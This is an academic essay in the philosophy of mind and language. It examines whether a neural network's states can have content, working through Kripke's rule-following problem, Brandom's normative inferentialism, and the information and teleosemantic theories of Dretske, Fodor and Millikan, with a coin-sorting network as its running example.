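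The ideal conditions would have to include a larger brain and a much longer life, because our actual dispositions are finite. Kripke replies that nobody knows what such a brain would do. It might go mad or start to compute quus, and he says such speculation "should be left to science writers and futurologists." Boghossian points out that this shows only that nobody can yet assert the theory, not that it is false. He objects instead that a theory of what someone means now should rely on the dispositions she has now. A Volkswagen Golf is not disposed to overtake a Bentley merely because it would do so if it were as powerful as a Ferrari. Similarly, if engineers enlarged the adding network and trained it again, the new network's answers would not show what the old one was disposed to do.

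C. B. Martin and John Heil offer a subtler defence, on which a person can have a disposition that never shows itself. David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, credits Martin with refuting the view, once common among philosophers, that calling a glass fragile just means that it would break if struck. In an example of Lewis's, a sorcerer stands ready to make a fragile glass unbreakable the moment anyone strikes it, so the glass is fragile but would not break. Perhaps people are likewise disposed to add numbers of any size, but something prevents them from doing it. Boghossian replies, following Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird, that the sorcerer is outside the glass, whereas the limits on a person's ability to add are part of that person.

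Martin and Heil also suggest that the ability to add is separate from the ability to take in numbers. A Turing machine, an idealised computer, has a table of instructions and a tape that holds its data, and the table alone determines which function it computes. Similarly, the adding network might contain a mechanism for carrying that would work on numbers of any length if the input layer could supply them. This is the most promising reply for networks, because engineers might find such a mechanism. Boghossian answers that we can ask which rule the mechanism follows, just as we asked which function the whole system computes. Any real mechanism will also wear out, and its physical description does not settle whether that is a malfunction.

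Boghossian illustrates this with an example from Edward Stabler. A wire carries electrical pulses from an input to an output, so it seems to compute the function that gives back whatever number it receives. Suppose the wire fails after the 57th pulse. Stabler says it still computes this function, because it would have kept passing pulses if it had remained a simple conductor. Boghossian replies that a designer could have wanted a wire that fails after 57 pulses, as part of a device that gives 0 for every larger number. For that designer, a wire that carried a 58th pulse would be faulty. Kripke likewise held that whether a machine malfunctions depends on what its designer intended.

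On this view, the two engineers with identical networks can both be right, each about her own copy, because the output 125 is correct in a machine built for plus and a mistake in one built for quus. But this standard comes from the engineers' intentions, which already have content, so it cannot explain how anything comes to have content in the first place. Teleosemantics tries to derive the standard from the history of selection or training instead. Boghossian doubts that evolutionary selection would depend on numbers that no creature could ever process, and the adding network never had to add a number above 56 during its training.

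### Simplicity and naturalness

Plus is simpler than quus, which needs an exception at 57. If the network's design and training favour simple functions, this could explain why it prints 125 for 57 + 68, but not why 125 is correct. Kripke argues that simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses when they do not know the facts. But his sceptic imagines someone who knows every fact about a person's behaviour and mental history, and claims that none of these facts amounts to the person meaning plus. If so, no fact would make the simpler hypothesis true.

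The appeal to *naturalness* is stronger. Lewis argued in 1983 that some properties mark real similarities between things and others do not, whatever anyone believes. On his view, if several interpretations fit a person's use of a word equally well, the word means the most natural of them. Plus is more natural than quus, so "+" means plus. Kripke's answer about simplicity does not apply to this proposal, because Lewis treats naturalness as part of what determines a word's meaning, not as evidence of some further fact. The proposal also offers a way to count the network's dropped carries as errors. The function that drops the carry after two nines fits the network's outputs slightly better than plus does, but it is much less natural.

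The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) explains how Kripke's sceptic could respond to any principle that assigns meanings to dispositions. If one principle assigns plus to a disposition, the sceptic can point to another that assigns quus to it, and the disposition does not determine which principle is right. Paul Horwich has argued that explanation may end here, with certain dispositions fixing certain meanings. Boghossian allows that explanations end somewhere, but thinks that some claims of this kind are clearly implausible. He compares them to Timothy Williamson's view that an exact number of hairs separates people who are bald from people who are not.

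I think the sceptic's response is no special problem for naturalists, because it applies equally to norms. A community may have a norm that people should answer "57 + 68" with the sum, but something must make it a norm about sums and not about quus. If the sceptic may always demand a further fact, norms fail his test just as dispositions do. A defender of naturalness still has to say how poorly a natural interpretation can fit and still be correct. The language models in Barman and colleagues' experiments could be bad at plus, or good at some function that resembles plus only for short numbers. We cannot use the rule "choose the most natural candidate that fits" to decide between these interpretations until someone specifies how closely a candidate must fit.

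### Whether a mistake has to break a norm

So far the question has been which outputs are mistakes. Kripke also claims that someone who means plus by "+" *should* answer "125", whereas a disposition concerns only what she will answer. If he is right, a theory could sort every right answer from every wrong one and still not explain why she should give the right ones.

The best-known argument for this claim comes from a 1989 paper by Boghossian, though he now says that the paper itself expressed considerable doubt about it. Applied to "copper", it has one premise and one conclusion:

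1. If "copper" means copper, then it is correct to apply "copper" to a thing if and only if that thing is copper.
2. So if "copper" means copper, people ought to apply "copper" to a thing if and only if it is copper.

Anandi Hattiangadi accepts premises like the first but denies that such conclusions follow. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss take the same position in *Against Content Normativity* (2009). "Correct" here can simply mean "true". The first premise then divides uses of the word into true and false ones, much as one could divide pebbles by whether they weigh more than a gram. Deriving an "ought" from this division requires another premise. Boghossian now agrees that a mistake, in the relevant sense, can simply be applying a word to something it does not apply to.

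Hattiangadi also objects to the conclusion itself, because it seems to require people to apply "copper" to every piece of copper in the universe, which nobody can do. Daniel Whiting, who defends the normative view, proposed that people ought to apply the word *only* to copper. Krister Bykvist and Hattiangadi replied that this is too weak, because it implies that nobody is obliged to call a coin copper if it isn't, but not that anyone is obliged to refrain. Whiting then suggested that people *may* apply the word to a thing if and only if it is copper, which avoids both problems. But this still relies on a step from truth to permission, and Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss deny that meaning alone justifies that step.

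Their view also has to account for the obvious sense in which a person who calls a nickel coin copper has done something wrong. They can explain it by other norms, such as a duty she may have not to mislead a buyer, or by her wish to be understood. The word's meaning can give her a reason to use it correctly without being normative itself, just as rain gives people a reason to take an umbrella if they want to stay dry. Whiting replies that a speaker who misapplies a word violates a semantic obligation even if nobody cares whether she tells the truth. In their encyclopedia article with Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini, Glüer and Wikforss argue that the normativist must explain why a theory of meaning needs this extra obligation. That seems a fair demand, even though Glüer and Wikforss are parties to the dispute. Both sides agree on which uses are true and which are false.

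The encyclopedia's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content* attribute a middle position to Allan Gibbard, on which the *concept* of meaning is normative but the *property* of meaning something is not. Boghossian allows for such views, comparing them to utilitarianism. A utilitarian can hold that "good" and "produces the most happiness" express different concepts but pick out the same property. So even if "K means copper" turned out to be a normative claim, a natural fact about the network might make it true.

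### What this leaves for Brandom

If Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss are right, K could be wrong about the plated coin without breaking a norm. K would be false because it represents the coin as copper and the coin is not copper. We would not need to add that the network ought to have done something else. Brandom could not then argue that K needs norms just because it must be able to be wrong.

Brandom's thesis would survive, however, because he claims that norms give words and states their conceptual content in the first place. The argument from correctness is meant to derive norms from the fact that a word already has a meaning. Someone who rejects that derivation can still ask what makes K a representation of copper, or "+" a sign for plus. If no natural facts settle this, then calling 5 the false answer to "57 + 68" assumes a meaning that the naturalist has not explained. If natural facts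 do settle it, through naturalness or in some other way, then the gerrymandering argument gives no reason to bring in norms.

Glüer and Wikforss also use a version of the regress against views like Brandom's. If a thinker gets her concepts by following rules, and following a rule means being guided by a grasp of what it requires, then she needs contentful thoughts before she can have any. If she can follow a rule without grasping it, it is unclear how following it differs from merely behaving regularly. Brandom accepts the first half of this dilemma, which is his own regress argument. He tries to answer the second half by appealing to norms implicit in a social practice, so he has to explain how a practice can be more than a regularity before anyone in it has stated a rule.

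The dispute over truth also does not settle what *conceptual* content requires. A naturalist could extend Hattiangadi's point to inference and say that the step from "this is copper" to "this conducts electricity" is good because it never leads from a truth to a falsehood, whether or not anyone ought to take it. Brandom would reply that this leaves out what it is to treat one claim as a reason for another. Alan Millar describes a kind of norm that fits Brandom's view better than the "oughts" that Hattiangadi attacks. On Millar's account, someone who uses a word takes part in a practice and so is committed to using the word as the practice requires, although she may have good reason to leave the practice instead. This commitment does not follow merely from some of her statements being true and others false.

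## Derive the content from norms of inference

A thermostat turns the heating on whenever a room falls below 18 °C. It may do this more reliably than the people who live there, but it doesn't think that the room is cold. For Brandom, a parrot that squawks "red" at red things likewise lacks the concept red, however reliable it is. Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, argues that flexibility wouldn't supply the concept, since a parrot that learned its response has no better claim to the concept than one that hatched with the same response. Training the parrot on a more complicated pattern, such as things that are red and round but not shiny, wouldn't help either.

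To show what is missing, Brandom imagines a wand with a light that goes on whenever it points at something "grivey". Its owner discovers that cats and doorknobs are grivey, and that dogs and microphones are not. He could sort everything this way without error and still not know what he had found out about the cat, because nothing follows from a thing's being grivey. Coloured stickers on boxes in an attic are similar. Someone clearing the attic can tell only that boxes with the same colour have something in common, until she learns that the owner wants the red ones thrown out. A red sticker then *describes* a box rather than merely labelling it.

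In this example, the red sticker makes it *appropriate* to throw the box out, even if the person forgets to do it. In the coin sorter, K also has a practical consequence, because it sends the coin to the copper bin, but this is a consequence only in the way that rust is a consequence of leaving iron in the rain. Brandom needs consequences that a classification makes appropriate, whereas the engineers' description of the weights includes only effects.

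Consequences can also distinguish contents that are supported by exactly the same evidence. Brandom is in a position to assert "I will write a book about Hegel" whenever he is in a position to assert "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel". But only the first implies that lightning won't strike him before he writes it. Likewise, the camera would trigger K in the same conditions whether K meant "copper" or "copper or copper-plated". But only "this is copper" rules out that a magnet will attract the coin, since the metal under copper plating could be steel.

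### Commitment, entitlement and incompatibility

In Brandom's account, someone who makes a claim undertakes a *commitment*. She becomes responsible for whatever follows from the claim and for defending it against a proper challenge. She has an *entitlement* to the claim if she has the right to make it, for instance because she can give a good reason. Two claims are *incompatible* if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* gives the example of a man who says he will work in his office all day tomorrow and that he will drive a friend to the airport in the afternoon. He can commit himself to both claims, but he isn't entitled to either.

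Brandom uses these notions to define three inferential relations:

- An inference *preserves commitment* if anyone committed to the premise is thereby committed to the conclusion. "This is copper" commits a speaker to "this conducts electricity".
- An inference *preserves entitlement* if entitlement to the premise gives a speaker some entitlement to the conclusion, unless something else counts against it. "This is copper" entitles a speaker to "this will turn green outdoors", but doesn't commit her to it, since someone may have lacquered the coin.
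- One claim *incompatibility-entails* another if everything incompatible with the conclusion is also incompatible with the premise. Whatever rules out that the coin is metal, such as its being made of wood, also rules out that it is copper, so "this is copper" entails "this is metal".

Incompatibility entailment is the strongest of these relations. Suppose the collector says that her coin is copper. Any good challenge to "it is metal" is also a challenge to "it is copper", so she can defend her claim only if she can also defend the claim that the coin is metal. She is therefore committed to its being metal. Brandom argues similarly that every inference that preserves commitment also preserves entitlement. He defines all of these relations by what speakers are committed and entitled to, without using truth or reference.

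Brandom adds three relations that connect claims with the world and with other people. In perception, people respond to things around them by making claims. In action, they respond to their commitments by changing things. In testimony, one person acquires an entitlement from another. He makes the "bold and potentially falsifiable" claim that we could, in principle, interpret and talk to the participants in any practice that has all six relations.

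### A conversation about a coin

Brandom calls the activity of tracking these commitments and entitlements *scorekeeping*. Suppose the collector puts a coin on a dealer's counter and says, "This is copper." The dealer updates his record of her. He first adds her commitments to the claims that the coin is copper, is metal, conducts electricity and melts at 1084 °C. He adds these because he accepts the inferences himself, even though she has never thought about melting points. Then he adds the entitlements that follow, such as the right to say that the coin will turn green outdoors. Finally, he removes her entitlement to anything incompatible with her commitments, such as the claim that the coin is an insulator.

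Her claim also permits the dealer to tell a customer that the coin is copper, unless he has some reason to object. If the customer asks how he knows, he may refer the customer to the collector. By treating the collector as reliable, he accepts an inference from her saying that a coin is copper to its being copper. People make a similar inference when they take a photocell's response as a sign of red light. But the dealer can also use *what the collector said* as a premise and ask her to defend it, which nobody can ask of a photocell.

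The dealer now brings a magnet close, and the coin jumps to it. "A magnet attracts it," he says. The collector saw this, so she is committed to two incompatible claims and entitled to neither. The meanings of her words require her to give something up, but they don't determine what. She could conclude that the coin is plated steel, or suspect a steel pin inside it. In Brandom's own example, a microbiologist infers from a patient's symptoms that a bacterium is *E. coli*, then sees it take up a stain that *E. coli* does not retain. She may doubt the symptoms, the record of exposure or the stain. If the collector decides that her coin is only copper-plated, the dealer deletes the melting point from her record and can no longer cite her to customers.

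The dealer and the collector each keep a separate score. If the dealer had believed that copper melts at 900 °C, he would have held the collector to that figure, and she could have objected that she wasn't committed to it. For Brandom, she is committed to what really follows, a melting point of 1084 °C, whatever either of them believes. Her commitment is a normative status, and the dealer's score records only his attitude to it.

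Brandom thinks the collector's predicament shows why content can't consist in causal role. If part of what makes something a belief is the behaviour it causes, a person could not have two beliefs that cause incompatible behaviour, yet people often hold incompatible beliefs. Commitments don't have this problem, because someone can be bound to do two things that she can't do together. But the argument seems weak against a theory that appeals to tendencies. One state in the sorter could push the arm towards the copper bin while another pushes it away, and the network would add the two contributions. Brandom regards appeals to merely statistical influence as ad hoc, but opposing tendencies are common in machines and in nature.

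### Three sentences in a table

Ulf Hlobil and Brandom give these ideas a mathematical form in *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* (2024). They start with a set of sentences and specify which sets of premises imply which conclusions. Three sentences about a coin are enough to show how this works:

- R: The coin is reddish.
- C: The coin is copper.
- M: A magnet attracts the coin.

Suppose that most reddish coins in circulation are copper and the rest are plated steel, and that old copper coins are often green. The table then shows, for every set of premises, whether the set is coherent and which of the three sentences it implies. "Trivially" means that the conclusion is one of the premises.

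| Premises | Coherent? | Implies R? | Implies C? | Implies M? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes | no | no | no |
| R | yes | trivially | **yes** | no |
| C | yes | no | trivially | no |
| M | yes | no | no | trivially |
| R, C | yes | trivially | trivially | no |
| R, M | yes | trivially | **no** | trivially |
| C, M | **no** | no | trivially | trivially |
| R, C, M | **no** | trivially | trivially | trivially |

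R implies C, but R and M together don't, so M *defeats* the implication. This can't happen in classical logic, where anything that follows from some premises still follows when one adds more. In classical logic, C and M would also imply every sentence, since they can't both be true. Hlobil and Brandom require neither property, so they can represent ordinary reasoning, in which new information often defeats a good inference.

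The entries can also be read normatively. R implies C because nobody is entitled to accept that the coin is reddish and deny that it is copper if they have nothing to add. They may be entitled to do so if they add that a magnet attracts the coin. A set such as C and M is incoherent because nobody is entitled to accept all of it, whatever else they deny.

The role of C consists of what it contributes as a premise and what supports it as a conclusion. As a premise, C is incoherent with M, which is acceptable on its own. As a conclusion, C follows from R alone but not from R and M together. Two sentences have the same role if exchanging one for the other never changes whether an implication is good or a set is coherent. "Die Münze ist aus Kupfer" would have the same role as C. "The coin is copper or copper-plated" would not, because it is compatible with M and follows from R and M together.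 The table therefore separates the two contents that the camera could not.

However, the table doesn't specify what makes an implication good. An engineer could make such a table for a network by writing "yes" wherever the states for the premises tend to cause the state for the conclusion, and then read causal roles off it in the same way. A functionalist can therefore accept the mathematics, so Brandom needs other arguments to show that the entries must record norms.

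### From "and" to "bird"

Brandom models his account of content on logical words. Two rules seem to exhaust the meaning of "and": from two sentences one may infer their conjunction, and from a conjunction one may infer either part. In their review *Brandom's Burdens* (2001), Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore doubt that this tells us much about words like "bird" or "xylophone". A theorist who believes in analytic truths could say that "bird" gets its content from the inferences that are good because of what it means, such as the one from "it is a bird" to "it is an animal". Brandom can't use meaning to pick out the good inferences, because he wants to explain meaning by inference.

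He also counts material inferences, such as the one from "lightning is seen now" to "thunder will be heard soon". Fodor and Lepore object that thunder follows lightning because of the laws of meteorology, not because of a rule of language. People don't know most of the inferences that facts about the world support. If grasping a concept means mastering all of them, they write, "then only God has any concepts."

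Brandom distinguishes the norms a concept imposes from a person's mastery of them. He says a metallurgist has mastered more of the inferences involving tellurium, a rare element, than he has, although both use the concept. In the same way, the collector can be bound by norms involving copper's melting point without knowing what it is. This answers Fodor and Lepore's charge that only God has concepts, which the copper example seems to illustrate. It doesn't answer their further question of what makes the metallurgist's concept the same as Brandom's. They think she may simply know more about tellurium. And if one person accepts the inference from "dog" to "animal" and another rejects it, they accept different norms, so we still face the question of which inferences matter, now put in terms of norms.

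Brandom's answer, according to *Brandom on the Normativity of Meaning* (Shapiro, 2004), is that no privileged group of inferences fixes content, so every materially good inference contributes to it. This is a form of holism, which some causal-role theories share. This answer is hard to accept because it implies that nobody will ever know the whole content of "copper", and that chemists who discover a new property of the metal also discover what people had committed themselves to by using the word.

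Fodor and Lepore also argue that inferential roles don't combine as meanings should. People can understand new sentences because the meanings of the words determine the meaning of the sentence. But suppose every copper coin in some town is a forgery. "This is a copper coin" would then support the conclusion "this is a forgery" there, though neither "this is copper" nor "this is a coin" would support it alone. Brandom starts with sentences instead of words. On his view, a community's use of some sentences settles how to use the words in them, and this settles the correct use of new sentences. Fodor and Lepore examine his attempt to show this for singular terms, expressions like "Pittsburgh" that stand for one thing, and conclude that it fails. Hlobil and Brandom's method lets one calculate the role of "R and C" from the roles of R and C, but it treats "the coin is copper" as a unit, so it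 doesn't show how the word "copper" contributes to that sentence's role.

### Whether commitment comes before meaning

A natural explanation of why "this is copper" entails "this melts at 1084 °C" is that the first sentence means that the thing is copper, the second means that it melts at 1084 °C, and copper melts at that temperature. Shapiro explains in the same way why a sentence calling an apple a ripe Winesap entails one calling it red. His explanation relies on what the sentences mean and a fact about apples, not on what speakers ought to do. He argues that Brandom has no good reason to demand more.

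Shapiro's argument relies on Brandom's view of truth. Brandom is a *deflationist*, who thinks that no theory can explain what truth consists in, and that calling "this is copper" true does little more than endorse the claim that this is copper. He can therefore explain why the sentence is true by saying that it means that this is copper, and that this is indeed copper, without deriving its truth from its inferential role. But people can express the entailment from "this is copper" to "this melts at 1084 °C" by saying that *if* the first sentence is true, then the second is true. If the truth of each sentence doesn't consist in any fact about social practice, it is hard to see how the truth of the conditional could. Shapiro concludes that a deflationist about truth should also be a deflationist about entailment.

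This threatens to reverse Brandom's explanation. Brandom says that "this is copper" means what it does partly because people who say it incur a commitment about melting. Shapiro suggests that they incur the commitment because of what the sentence means. He admits that it is hard to settle which of two things explains the other. But he thinks Brandom needs an argument for explaining meaning by commitments rather than the reverse, and that the argument Brandom offers depends on a demand for explanation that Brandom's deflationism undermines.

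The objection removes a motive for Brandom's theory, but it doesn't explain where content comes from. The short explanation assumes what the two sentences mean, so it can't explain why K means copper. Shapiro leaves open both a naturalistic answer and the view that no answer is needed. That second view may be acceptable for English sentences, which everyone agrees have meanings, but it is much less satisfying for K, since people disagree about whether K means anything.

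Shapiro keeps Brandom's account of what people do when they *attribute* meaning. Someone who takes a sentence to mean that a coin is copper holds anyone who asserts it to everything that follows from it, and lets others rely on the assertion if the speaker was entitled to make it. An engineer who says that K means copper would then be licensing people to conclude from K that the coin is copper, as well as describing activations. This leaves open whether she could also hold the sorter responsible for a mistake.

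### Norms that nobody has stated

Brandom has to explain how a practice can contain norms before anyone has stated a rule. In *Making It Explicit*, he imagines a community that beats anyone who enters a certain hut without a leaf from a particular tree. Its members treat such entries as incorrect without saying so. But if an entry were incorrect just because people punish it, the community could never punish the wrong person. The beatings would also fit many different rules, as the child's sums did. Brandom therefore makes the norm depend on whom it would be *correct* to punish. Shapiro notes that commitments in Brandom's account similarly depend on how people *ought* to keep score, not on how they do. So the account doesn't reduce norms to behaviour, and Brandom doesn't claim that it does.

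The philosopher Stephen Turner thinks there are no such norms. In the dissertation *Making Meaning* (2024), which began as a defence of Brandom, Reinikainen sets out Turner's case and largely accepts it. Turner objects that normativists give one description of human behaviour a special status. They say that reasoning is essentially normative, and that anyone who describes it causally has changed the subject. Turner thinks their arguments for this tend to be circular.

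Reinikainen also presents an alternative that Turner draws from Davidson. Suppose a man calls a nickel coin "copper". A listener can decide that he is wrong about the coin, or that he uses "copper" for something else. If she always changed her interpretation of his words, he could never be wrong and their usage would diverge. If she always found him wrong, she would have no basis for interpreting him. So she chooses the interpretation that makes the best overall sense of what he says and does. She needs the notion of a mistake, but she doesn't have to think that he is *responsible* for using the word as she does. Davidson imagined a speaker who talks like everyone else but feels no obligation to, just as she walks upright without thinking that she should. He saw no reason to deny that such a person speaks a language.

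Two defenders of norms, Jaroslav Peregrin and Matthias Kiesselbach, reply that norms are visible only from inside a practice. For Peregrin, someone who calls an inference correct isn't reporting a fact that an outside observer could check, but endorsing a rule, much as someone who swears an oath takes on a duty. Reinikainen answers that even if participants can't help treating one another as bound by norms, it doesn't follow that they are. Brandom's later work suggests another reply, which Reinikainen calls the "Always Already" argument. A sceptic who questions whether there are norms is making a claim, and so already takes some norms of reasoning to be in force. But this shows at most that she can't consistently avoid treating norms as binding, not that they are binding.

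Turner's alternative doesn't establish a causal account of content either. Davidson's listener works out what a speaker believes and means by using beliefs that already have content, so her success doesn't explain how anything comes to have content. Turner's alternative does weaken one argument for Brandom, because it makes it doubtful that people must hold one another responsible to understand each other. Brandom would need a different argument for his claim that content *consists* in normative relations.

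### How the first speakers could have begun

To keep score, a person apparently has to recognise that someone has made a claim and intend to hold him to it. Recognising and intending seem to be states with content. If content comes only from scorekeeping, the first scorekeepers needed states with content before any scorekeeping could have produced them. Daniel Hutto and Glenda Satne have raised this problem for Brandom and other *neo-pragmatists*, who explain content by social practice.

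Hutto and Satne's own solution, in *The natural origins of content* (2015), is to distinguish content from *intentionality*, a mind's being directed at something. They urge philosophers to give up the assumption that intentionality always involves content. A frog that snaps at a fly, for example, could be directed at the fly without representing it to be any particular way. Creatures with this simpler kind of intentionality might come to copy and correct one another, and content would appear only when their practices became complex enough.

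Heras-Escribano (2025), in *Radical Enactivism and the Neo-Pragmatist Problem of the Origins of Content*, objects that this proposal assumes the transition it should explain. It relies on biological mechanisms that lead animals to recognise one another and conform, but it explains little about how they work or how they lead to anything that could be true or false. Heras-Escribano would start instead from ecological psychology, which studies how animals perceive the opportunities for action around them. He combines this with the view that talk of social norms doesn't describe anything.

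Brandom's defenders can also reply that the objection confuses what conceptual content consists in with how it first arose. Brandom explains the first, and he can do so without explaining the second. A move counts as castling only under the rules of chess, but nobody had to castle in order to invent the game. Neo-pragmatists can also accept that creatures without language perceive things, pursue goals and respond skilfully to one another. For example, a group could drive away an animal that eats out of turn without thinking that the animal has broken a rule.

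This reply removes the circle if the earlier skills don't require conceptual content. It doesn't show that those skills were enough to produce scorekeeping, and someone would still have to explain how driving an animal away developed into asking for a reason. If no such development were possible, that would be evidence against Brandom's theory, since humans did begin to make claims.

### Animals, infants and silent thought

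Brandom's account allows that animals and infants can feel, perceive, learn, sort things and act skilfully. He sees little point in arguing over the word "concept", and is content to let others apply it to mere labels "so as not to be beastly to the beasts". He mentions human infants, parts of the brain and some complex computer programs as other possible cases. But calling these labels concepts does not give them the inferential consequences of genuine descriptions.

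Some animal behaviour looks like inference. In a story attributed to the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, a dog chasing its prey comes to a place where three roads meet. It sniffs at two of them, finds no scent and runs down the third without sniffing. Brandom could say that the dog moves reliably from one state to another but doesn't treat anything as a reason. A functionalist might say that it reasoned by elimination. They could agree about everything the dog does and still disagree about whether its states have conceptual content.

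Silent human thought raises a different problem, because when the collector judges to herself that a coin is copper, nobody hears a claim they could keep score of. Brandom regards judging as the private counterpart of asserting. Public practice gives "this is copper" its inferential role, and the collector learns to make the claim, defend it and withdraw it when a magnet attracts the coin. She can then undertake the same commitment without speaking. Her judgement has the content of the assertion because it makes her answerable for the same things. If she pays the price of a copper coin and her husband asks why, she will have to defend her unspoken judgement that it is copper.

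Something must also connect this commitment to a particular state of her brain. Presumably a neural state is her judgement that the coin is copper because it makes her ready to say so if asked, to expect the coin to conduct electricity, and to reconsider when she sees the magnet. So even if norms determine what the judgement means, causal facts seem to determine which physical state, if any, carries that meaning.

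Fodor and Lepore favour the opposite order, in which thoughts have content first and public words inherit it. That makes it easy to see how infants could think before they learn to speak. Brandom would have to describe what infants do in terms of skills and labels, and explain how they gradually become able to make commitments of their own.

K could acquire a meaning from public language in a much less demanding way. Engineers might connect it to a display that shows the word "copper", which would mean copper because English speakers read it that way. If the engineers changed the label to "reddish", the meaning would change even though K had not. An outsider can't change the content of the collector's judgement by relabelling her brain, because she undertakes the commitment herself. K could inherit content as her judgement does only if it were a state of something that can undertake commitments.

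## Derive the content from information and function

The coin sorter undertakes no commitments, so if K means anything in its own right, its content must come from something else. Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan have each tried to say what that could be without relying on any notion of meaning. Brandom (2001), in *Modality, Normativity, and Intentionality*, calls this conceptual engineering because they describe what would be enough to make a state a representation, whether or not human brains work that way. Their theories are therefore easy to try out on a machine.

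### What K carries information about

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske uses a much stricter notion of information than the one on which any correlation will do. Setting aside what the receiver already knows, K carries the information that a coin is copper just when

P(copper | K) = 1 and P(copper) < 1.

Imagine that engineers run 300 coins through the sorter, with these invented results:

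| Coins | Tested | Produce K |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 100 | 95 |
| Copper-plated steel | 100 | 90 |
| Nickel | 100 | 0 |

K arises for 185 coins, of which 95 are copper, so P(copper | K) is 95/185, or about 0.51. But all 185 are either copper or copper-plated steel, so P(copper or plated | K) is 1, although only two thirds of the coins in the test were copper or plated. If the test is a good guide to the real probabilities, K carries the information that a coin is copper or copper-plated, but not that it is copper, and so K is correct for every plated coin that triggers it.

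The *disjunction problem* is that whenever a state seems to be wrong about something, a theorist can widen the state's content to include that thing, and the correlations don't rule this out. Brandom gives the example of someone who mistakes an echidna for a porcupine. If we widen the content to "porcupine or echidna", that person counts as having identified the animal correctly.

Lowering the required probability below 100% doesn't help. On a belt with 990 copper coins for every ten plated ones, about 99% of the coins that produce K would be copper, but all of them would be copper or plated, so the wider content would still fit better. Dretske also insisted on certainty because information should survive being passed along. Under a 95% threshold, K could make it 95% likely that the coin was copper, and the arm's movement could make it 95% likely that K had occurred, yet the movement might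 make it only about 90% likely that the coin was copper.

A morning when only copper coins happened to come down the belt wouldn't help either. Brandom points out that even if all the coins in his pocket are copper, it doesn't follow that a nickel coin would have been copper if it had been in his pocket. Dretske's account similarly requires probabilities that reflect laws, and no law keeps plated coins off the belt.

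A related problem is how to determine which link in a causal chain a state represents. In Brandom's example, a bell moves the air, the air moves a dog's eardrum, a nerve carries the signal and the dog salivates. The later links correlate better with salivation than the earlier ones, because something other than a bell could have moved the air. Similarly, K carries better information about photographs than about coins or their metal, because after training it always arises for certain arrays of pixels and never for others.

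Dretske answered in 1981 that a state gets its content during a learning period, when a teacher makes sure it responds only to the right things. The content then stays fixed, so later responses to other things are errors. Fodor objected that learning has no clear stopping point. This objection doesn't apply to the coin sorter, because its engineers freeze the weights on a particular day. But Fodor also pointed out that the wrong things would have triggered the state during the learning period if the teacher had presented them. If a plated coin would have produced K on the first day, K never carried the information that a coin was copper, even if no plated coin appeared until a year later.

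### Fodor's asymmetrical dependence

Fodor's own proposal, developed in *A Theory of Content* (1990), is that mistakes depend on correct uses but not the reverse. The collector sometimes calls plated steel "copper" because it looks like the metal she correctly calls "copper". If she no longer used the word for copper, she would have no reason to use it for plated steel. But if she started carrying a magnet, she could stop misapplying the word to plated steel and would still call copper "copper".

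For K, the condition of *asymmetrical dependence* is roughly this:

1. It is a law that copper coins cause K.
2. Plated coins also cause K.
3. If copper coins didn't cause K, plated coins wouldn't either.
4. If plated coins didn't cause K, copper coins still would.

If all four are true, K means copper and is wrong about plated coins. The first two look true, at least if laws can have exceptions (five of the hundred copper coins failed to produce K). The other two concern what would happen if things were different, which is hard to test in a brain. The sorter seems ideal for testing them because engineers can alter the network and run it again, but the result depends on what they alter.

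They might start with small changes to the weights. Photographs of copper and plated coins look nearly the same, so most changes that stop K from responding to one kind will also stop it from responding to the other. Condition 3 then holds but condition 4 fails, and K seems to mean something that both kinds of coin share, such as having a reddish surface.

They could also keep the network fixed and vary the coins. If copper were blue, copper plating would be blue too, and neither kind of coin would cause K. If plated coins had a dull finish, they would stop causing K, but solid copper coins would still cause it. On this test, K passes both conditions and means copper. But if someone lacquered every solid copper coin green, only the plated coins would cause K, and condition 3 would fail.

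Fodor's theory excludes some of these tests. The dependence he describes is between laws, so the lacquer, which affects only particular coins, may not count. It is also a dependence that holds now, not one that explains how the system learned, so the engineers can't settle the matter by retraining the network from scratch and watching which response develops first. But they would still have to choose between altering the weights and altering the look of the metal, and the obvious way to choose is to decide first what K means. The collector's case seems clearer because she has a magnet and other ways to correct herself, whereas the sorter has only a camera.

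Brandom expects naturalists to keep finding new strategies despite such difficulties, which he doesn't regard as fatal. He concludes only that facts about what would happen in other circumstances don't directly explain what counts as correct. A naturalist could instead start with a kind of correctness that biologists already use.

### What K is for

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, so a heart that thumps without pumping has failed. On a widely held view, natural selection makes pumping the function, since animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood. Teleosemantics explains misrepresentation as a similar failure to perform a function. Brandom agrees that this explanation isn't circular, because a heart can have a function without anyone having intended anything.

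Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, find that naturalists have converged on two conditions for content. A state must carry information about something, and the system must use that information in a way suited to dealing with that thing. Neither condition leaves room for error until we add what the state is *supposed* to respond to or do, which a history of selection can provide. K could then go wrong by arising for the wrong coin, or by arising for the right one and sending the arm to the wrong bin.

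Dretske's example of magnetic bacteria shows that functions don't make the disjunction problem disappear. The bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north. In the Northern Hemisphere, where they live, this pull also leads them down into deeper water, which has less of the oxygen that is poisonous to them. If someone holds a bar magnet near the surface, the bacteria swim up and die. Dretske remarks that their sensory mechanism is working perfectly well. Whether it has misrepresented anything depends on whether its function is to indicate magnetic fields or water that is low in oxygen.

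Millikan, in a theory first published in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), looks at what *uses* the state. The bacterium's swimming mechanism needs the magnets to point towards water with little oxygen, because bacteria of this kind survived only when the magnets did so. The magnets therefore represent where such water is, and they misrepresent it under the bar magnet. In the network's case, the arm uses K. If training preserved K because the arm put copper into the copper bin, then the arm needs the coin to be copper, and K misrepresents the plated coin.

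Millikan's theory does not require K to be reliable. The function of sperm is to reach an egg, although few do. K could therefore mean copper even on a belt where most of the coins that trigger it are plated steel, which Dretske's 1981 definition rules out. Her theory also avoids the difficulty about photographs, because the arm's success depends on what the coin is made of, however it looks in a photograph.

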